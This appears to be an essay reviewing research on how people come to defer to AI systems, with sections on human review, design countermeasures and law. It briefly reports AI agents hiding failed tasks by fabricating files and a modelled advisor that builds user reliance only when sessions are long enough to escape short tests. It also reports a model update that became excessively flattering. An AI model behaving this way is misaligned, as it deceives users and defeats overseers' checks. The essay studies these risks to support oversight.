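In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared some operators of automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, even if she had little control over what it did. This protects the technology and the company behind it.

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, who was behind the wheel to take over if necessary, had been watching her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had already found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Federal investigators blamed Vasquez's inattention, but also criticised Uber's safety culture and its failure to guard against operators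 becoming complacent.

Vasquez fits Elish's idea only partly, because she could have braked if she had been watching the road. But Uber had asked her to stay alert for hours in a car that usually drove itself without trouble, the situation Bainbridge had warned about 35 years earlier. The branch managers in the Post Office case fit better, because they were the ones who went to prison even though they couldn't inspect Horizon's code or correct its figures.

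### The company behind the machine

Someone who defers to a chatbot is also deferring to whoever can change it. Earp and colleagues call relationships with AI systems "layered" because a provider stands behind the system and shapes what it can do. They compare this to parents who hire a nanny. The nanny has some authority over the child, within limits the parents set. If the parents have to let her go, they will try to make it easier for the child because they care about him. An AI provider that withdraws a chatbot because it has found a better use for its computers has no comparable reason to look after the chatbot's users.

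A provider can also keep the system running but change how it behaves toward people. In 2023, after an update, the companion app Replika stopped responding to users' sexual advances. Berzuk and colleagues describe an outcry so severe that the company posted information about suicide prevention. The company later restored the feature for existing users, but they had no say in the original change, which altered what many of them considered a relationship.

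Replika's users noticed the change, and users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed when it began in May 2025 to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. But a more careful change could shift what millions of people hear about a policy or a product without any single answer seeming odd. People can reduce this risk by running a model on their own computers, as Earp and colleagues point out, but most users of a clinic's robot or an employer's scheduling software can't do that.

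### Advice from a system with faulty goals

A system that can only talk may seem safe because people can ignore it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, challenges this with a mathematical model in which following advice today makes a person more likely to follow it tomorrow. The model tracks her reliance, which is the share of her behaviour that follows the advice:

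next reliance = (1 − fading) × current reliance + growth × (1 − current reliance)

Say, with invented numbers, that she starts by following 20% of the advice. The system's messages build reliance at a rate of 0.1, and it fades at a rate of 0.05. After one round, her reliance is:

0.95 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.27

If nothing changes, her reliance levels off at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.05), or about two thirds, where it grows as fast as it fades. She is still free to ignore any piece of advice, but most of what she does now depends on the system's recommendations.

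Oberman then supposes that the system's goal is to win approval in each round, whether or not its advice serves the user's interests. Building up her reliance is worthwhile for the system only if the relationship lasts long enough for later approval to make up for what it gives up early on. In one worked example, the system's best strategy is to cultivate reliance at some point in a session of sixteen rounds, but never in a session of fifteen. A developer who tested it only in short sessions would see nothing wrong. Inspecting its advice might not help either, because a message can flatter the user and build reliance while telling her to do what she would have done anyway.

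The model is deliberately simple and leaves out people who use advice as information for a plan of their own, such as a driver who guesses from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead and chooses a third route. It also shows an ideal strategy, which real chatbots may not find. Still, a system with a slightly wrong goal and a user who has stopped questioning it are enough for this to happen, even if the system doesn't want power.

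There is some evidence that AI systems hide problems from the people who rely on them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that couldn't complete a task hid the failure, for example by fabricating files. They worry that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't check could hide problematic behaviour there.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. They say economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, through votes, boycotts and strikes, and because these systems depend on people. In the United States, around 60% of national income goes to labour, and household spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to keep citizens educated and reasonably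 content.

If AI systems do most work more cheaply than people, companies and governments no longer need people to do it. Companies stop paying wages, so people have less to spend and less influence over what the economy produces. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its voters. Losing influence in one area makes losing it in another more likely, since companies that grew rich by replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. In the end, people would be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", possibly even to feed themselves. Or they might live comfortably in a booming economy that they had no power to direct.

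Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People organise, strike and vote for parties that promise to stop things they dislike, and technology has often taken unexpected turns. English students took four days to get rid of the model that had lowered their grades. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect the people and firms that hold out to lose to competitors. The students' government also still needed voters and future workers, which gave the students an advantage that Kulveit and colleagues argue could disappear.

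*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. For example, a patient can get the operation she wants without controlling her surgeon, provided she can choose another surgeon or refuse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that people who depend on AI systems or temporarily delegate decisions to them are permanently disempowered only if they have no realistic way to regain their influence.

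In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit argues that common proposals for protecting people from any one of these changes tend to move the problem from one institution to another. For instance, the state could tax AI companies and share out the money, but only if people still control the state. That becomes harder to ensure if the state no longer depends on their work or taxes. This is a good answer to anyone who treats each institution separately, but it doesn't show that all of them would fail, or that people would wait until they had lost their leverage before acting.

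### Deference without displacement

Economic displacement and individual deference could each reduce human influence without the other. Suppose two banks use the same software to assess loans. The first keeps all its loan officers, but they approve whatever the software recommends. The second dismisses its officers, who had never trusted the software and had caught many of its mistakes.

At the first bank, people still have jobs, wages and the formal power to say no, but they have stopped using that power, so the software's errors reach customers with a person's signature on them. At the second, people never deferred to the software, but they have lost their income and can no longer correct a decision or threaten to strike. Most of the argument about wages and taxes concerns the second bank, and it would apply even if everyone regarded AI systems as tools with no authority.

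Deference matters more for deliberate steering. A voter who asks a chatbot which party to support, or a minister who signs what a system drafts, still takes part in politics but contributes less of their own judgement. Sharma and colleagues think such deference could come before displacement. People may first compete with teams that pair a human with an AI system. If those teams win because they are faster, and their human members mostly defer to the AI, important work could drift away from human values while humans still appear to be doing it.

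Deference could also make people easier to replace. After the loan officers at the first bank have automatically approved recommendations for a few years, its directors may reasonably ask why the bank still employs them. The officers could still refuse bad recommendations, but they may be out of practice at recognising them.

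## Ways to limit undue deference

Loan officers who have stopped questioning their software might start again if the bank made them assess each application before seeing the recommendation. This could reduce deference based on the software's apparent competence, because an officer who has already decided to refuse a loan can compare her own view with the recommendation, and must change her mind to follow advice to approve it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a family of such "cognitive forcing" measures, which interrupt quick judgements so that people think a problem through. They began in fields such as medicine and aviation, with checklists and rules requiring doctors to consider another diagnosis before accepting the first.

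### Answering first and slowing down

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters if the doctor or the AI gives an opinion first, using 70 doctors and a version of GPT-4. In one group, 43 doctors diagnosed written cases before seeing the AI's assessment and a summary of where the two agreed and differed. The other 27 could use the AI from the start. Doctors who answered first scored 75% before they saw the AI's assessment and 82% afterwards. Those who had the AI from the start scored 85%, but the three-point difference could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the doctors who started with the AI did significantly better.

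The AI in the trial was usually right, so the doctors had little bad advice to resist. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system, and the transcripts suggested that these answers influenced the AI's assessment, even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently. Its second opinion may therefore repeat the doctor's mistake. The bank could avoid this problem by keeping the officer's answer from the software until both assessments were complete.

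Answering before consulting an AI also takes time. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to write a reasoned decision based on documents of varying reliability. With 30 minutes, people who began without a chatbot wrote better essays than those who had one from the start. With 10 minutes, the result reversed. The groups rated their own critical thinking almost equally, so participants might not have known which arrangement worked better for them.

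Answering before seeing the AI's advice also protects some people more than others. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from an AI's. Participants switched to the AI's answer in 82% of the cases where they had been least confident and 36% of those where they had been most confident. A loan officer may therefore still abandon a correct decision she is unsure of, or keep a wrong one she is sure of. The form should also let her say that she doesn't know, since *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people admit this less readily when they have AI advice, even if the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy.

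A simpler measure is to require a pause before a consequential choice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested a 30-second wait and two other measures meant to make people think before relying on AI advice. Taken together, the three reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people tended to dislike the measures that worked best. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three measures of this kind didn't reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The measures worked particularly badly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most.

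*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) tested six deliberately awkward chatbots with 24 people doing short writing tasks. One made users draft their own reply first, and another hid its answer again after 15 seconds. All six increased workload, time and people's sense that the writing was their own. That stronger sense of ownership doesn't necessarily mean people judged the text independently, and some of the extra effort went into dealing with the interface instead of the task.

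A longer pause might weaken the influence of closeness too. The student whose companion app tells her to drop a course might decide differently after a night's sleep and a talk with her tutor. However, these experiments tested much shorter delays. A pause also does nothing about outcome control, since a woman who takes a tablet because she is afraid of losing her Tuesday visits will still be afraid of losing them the next day.

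### Showing uncertainty

Developers could show users where a chatbot's answers are doubtful, to bring its apparent competence closer to its real competence. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw only the answers. Others also saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, scores for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on doubtful words.

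The shading made people agree with the model more often. The two kinds of confidence score didn't, but they made people less confident in their own answers, and people who saw scores for each step checked the web less. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Some people may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking, although the scores came from the same model as the answers and such scores are often too high.

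*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises research in which hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate. It also describes an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a system's observed accuracy affected people more than its stated confidence. Where results come quickly, feedback of the kind that helped Jones and colleagues' participants may therefore work better than a warning.

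A system can also withhold doubtful advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI that advised on every personal finance decision with one that stayed silent on some of them. People who thought they knew a lot about finance accepted more advice from the selective system, apparently because they had fewer recommendations to reconcile with their own views, while other people tended to accept less.

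All the advice in the experiment was appropriate, so it was good that confident users accepted more of it. But the researchers chose at random when the system stayed silent, so its silences were unrelated to the quality of the advice it did give. A system that gives poor advice might gain influence over confident users in the same way.

### When reasons help

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested explanations and links to sources with 308 people. Each answered eight factual questions with help from a model that was right half the time.

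| What came with the model's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources alone led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, although people opened a source only about a quarter of the time. The questions were deliberately hard, which probably explains why wrong answers were often more convincing than right ones.

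Which design is best depends on how accurate the model is. With a model that is right half the time, people who see only sources get 52.6% of answers right, compared with 47.7% for those who see only explanations. If the model were right 90% of the time and people behaved in the same way, the order would reverse:

explanation only: 0.9 × 78.2 + 0.1 × 17.2 = 72.1%

sources only: 0.9 × 73.4 + 0.1 × 31.8 = 69.2%

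A developer who tested only average accuracy would then choose to show explanations, even though people who saw them still accepted more than 80% of wrong answers.

Extra detail can mislead people in other ways. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants judged used-car prices with an AI system that could show separate assessments based on the photos and the specifications. When the two assessments agreed, participants rejected 25% of the system's errors if they were shown the assessments, compared with 37.5% if they were not. Yet the system was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Both came from the same model, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent valuers.

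Reasons seem to help more when users have the knowledge to check them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked without AI. Another group saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, a format that doctors use to avoid settling on one too early. When the top diagnosis was wrong, this group adopted it at least 63% of the time, compared with at most 31% for radiologists who saw a single wrong diagnosis without detailed reasons.

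Part of the benefit may have come from more accurate diagnoses rather than from the way they were explained. The step-by-step answers were right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the single diagnoses and 65% for the first diagnosis on each list. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

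Non-experts may do worse when an AI gives written reasons for its suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which concerned tutoring decisions, text explanations increased reliance on wrong suggestions, while highlighting the relevant passages did not. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, that suggest a reason. In those studies, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem alone. For the tenant with a question about his deposit, a link to the one relevant paragraph might be easy enough to check, but a page of fluent legal reasoning would not.

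### The trouble with making a machine a peer

A clinic could reduce its robot's formal authority by not calling it a nurse and by giving it a less commanding manner, but this may not make the robot less persuasive. Saunderson and Nejat's robot was more persuasive as a peer, and Chang and colleagues' robot got more compliance while seeming to have less authority. Berzuk and colleagues mention another robot, Boxie, that got people to share a great deal of personal information because it was "adorable and unthreatening".

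Giving a robot a title may make people wary, because they may question whether it deserves the title. They have less reason to question a friendly suggestion. Dropping the title might therefore reduce the robot's practical authority while increasing its influence over what people believe.

One reason to avoid giving robots grand titles is that a false title misleads people about what a machine can do. Another is that people can more easily refuse a peer without feeling disobedient. But a developer can't assume that a robot with a humbler title is safer. To find out, she would need to have the robot make some deliberately wrong suggestions and measure how often people follow them under each title. Asking people how much authority the robot seems to have could give the opposite answer.

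She could also limit what the robot does after someone says no. If the robot records that the elderly woman declined her pill and tells a human nurse, it doesn't need to lower its head and ask again in a hurt voice. This deals with the woman's closeness to the robot more directly than a notice that the robot has no feelings, which she already knows.

### What developers tell their models to do

Training can affect both closeness and apparent competence because it influences how a chatbot replies when a user offers it authority. The main developers publish documents describing the behaviour they want. In its Model Spec, OpenAI instructs its models not to flatter users or simply agree with them. In October 2025 the company added a section on respecting people's real-world ties, which discourages replies that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

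Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks it to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and warns against flattery and encouraging reliance that isn't in a person's interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while also showing concern for whether they have other people to turn to.

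Asking whether people would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on an AI is a sensible test, but it is hard to apply to the cases that matter most. A student who has discussed every decision with a companion app for six months might well endorse her reliance on it, partly because of those conversations.

Written rules also don't guarantee that a model will follow them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become excessively flattering, though the Model Spec already had a rule against this. The company said a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because other tests and users' reactions looked good.

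Outside researchers have started to check compliance. *SpecEval* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own documents and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon and colleagues, 2025) tested behaviour such as leaving important decisions to users and keeping social boundaries, and found that support for users' control was generally low to moderate. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did.

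Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the results may not describe current ones. *SpecEval* and *HumanAgencyBench* also used AI models as judges. In addition, a reply that looks respectful in a single test could still build dependence over months.

### What a human reviewer needs

An institution can limit a system's outcome control by requiring a person to approve its decisions. This works only if the reviewer has enough time, the right information, competence and the power to overrule the system. The Cigna doctors who reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each claim didn't have enough time. The nurse in Arkansas lacked the information to explain the cut to Tammy Dobbs's care and the power to reverse it.

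People who review an AI system's decisions need to see the original case. A benefits officer who sees only the software's summary can check whether its conclusion follows from the summary, but not whether the summary left out a payslip. Reviewers also need to be able to overrule the system in practice. If approving a decision takes one click and overriding it takes a two-page justification, staff will learn that their employer prefers approval.

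Competence is hard to guarantee even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly after a correct suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
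|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of these cases wrong. The proportion of wrong suggestions was artificial, so the figures don't predict how often this happens in hospitals. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to check, so reviewers may be least reliable on the cases where an institution most wants a second opinion.

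Appeals test how well review works only for decisions that people challenge. An institution could also pick a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed and have someone decide them again without seeing the first result.

Planted errors test the reviewers themselves. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and recording whether screeners notice. At the benefits office, suppose staff check 100 claims and find two errors, which suggests an error rate of 2%. The manager has also mixed in 20 claims with deliberate mistakes, and staff catch only eight of them, or 40%. If they miss real errors at the same rate, a better estimate is:

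0.02 / 0.4 = 0.05, or 5%

Planting errors in an AI system's output can show whether people have begun checking it less carefully, which may not be visible in ordinary records. Planted errors may also keep people alert by making errors less rare. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

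The correction works only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. Staff who catch every missing signature may still overlook a plausible income figure for the wrong year. The office must also remove the planted claims before anyone pays them.

### What the law requires

Most of the relevant laws deal with outcome control. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include recruiting staff, marking exams and deciding on public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" ("automation bias").

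The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 26 will require organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article explicitly mentions the time overseers need, and people who know about automation bias may still be unable to resist it. An audit that tests whether overseers catch planted errors would be stronger evidence of effective oversight than a training certificate.

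Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, people can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

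The word "solely" in Article 22 seems to let an employer avoid the rule by adding a person who approves everything. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this by saying that the person's review must be more than a token gesture, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to deal with someone. The company that calculated the score can therefore fall under Article 22 because the lender defers to it.

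In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one bill on automated management in October 2025, but on 30 September 2026 he signed a law against firing decisions made by AI alone. Much of the law's effect depends on what counts as "alone", since a manager could approve a dismissal without reading the file. The state's privacy regulations, with compliance due by 1 January 2027, offer a useful standard for human involvement in significant decisions. The person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

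Other laws address how close people become to AI systems. China's rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. In a draft published in December 2025, its internet regulator told providers not to make dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal, and to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. New York has required companion chatbots since November 2025 to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. California's companion law, in force since January 2026, requires similar reminders for users the operator knows are children. Both states also require procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

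Many users don't need to be reminded that they're talking to software. People who call Claude "Master" generally know this, and if Berzuk and colleagues are right, knowing it may not protect them from undue deference. A ban on designing for dependence would address the problem more directly, but a regulator would have to distinguish an AI companion that people return to because it helps from one that makes leaving difficult.

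A few laws restrict the roles and titles that AI systems can take. Since January 2026, California has barred AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy in August 2025, though licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. The Illinois law removes a role in which people might defer too readily to AI, but it may also leave some people who can't afford a therapist without help.

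### The harm of too little deference

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) says that ignoring advice better than one's own judgement can be as harmful as relying on a system too much. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked on written cases. Doctors with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. If those results held in real practice, a doctor who set aside the model's answers would harm some patients.

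Measures that make people more sceptical in general can add to this harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system is right 90% of the time and its user is right 60% of the time. If a warning leads her to replace 20 of its answers, chosen at random, with her own, about 12 of the 20 will be right instead of about 18. The warning would help only if she rejected mostly wrong answers, and few of the measures in these trials clearly improved people's ability to tell which answers were wrong.

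People can tire of even good advice. In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment, when the AI advised on every decision, confident users accepted less of its advice over time, although none of it was inappropriate. Requiring people to approve every trivial output could similarly use up the attention they need for the few important ones.

The evidence for deferring to AI in medicine is limited when it comes from written cases, because somebody has already examined the patient and decided which facts to include. A doctor who always followed the model might also lose the skill to notice when it was wrong. These are reasons to test a system on real work and keep people in practice, but they don't justify withholding it from a patient who has no doctor to ask.

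The argument from accuracy is strongest for advice that people are free to ignore and can check for themselves, and much weaker for systems that control outcomes. If a benefits office replaced staff who got 10% of claims wrong with software that got 5% wrong, it would make 50 fewer mistakes in every 1,000 claims. The 50 people whose claims the software got wrong would still need someone with the time to read their files and the power to change the decision.
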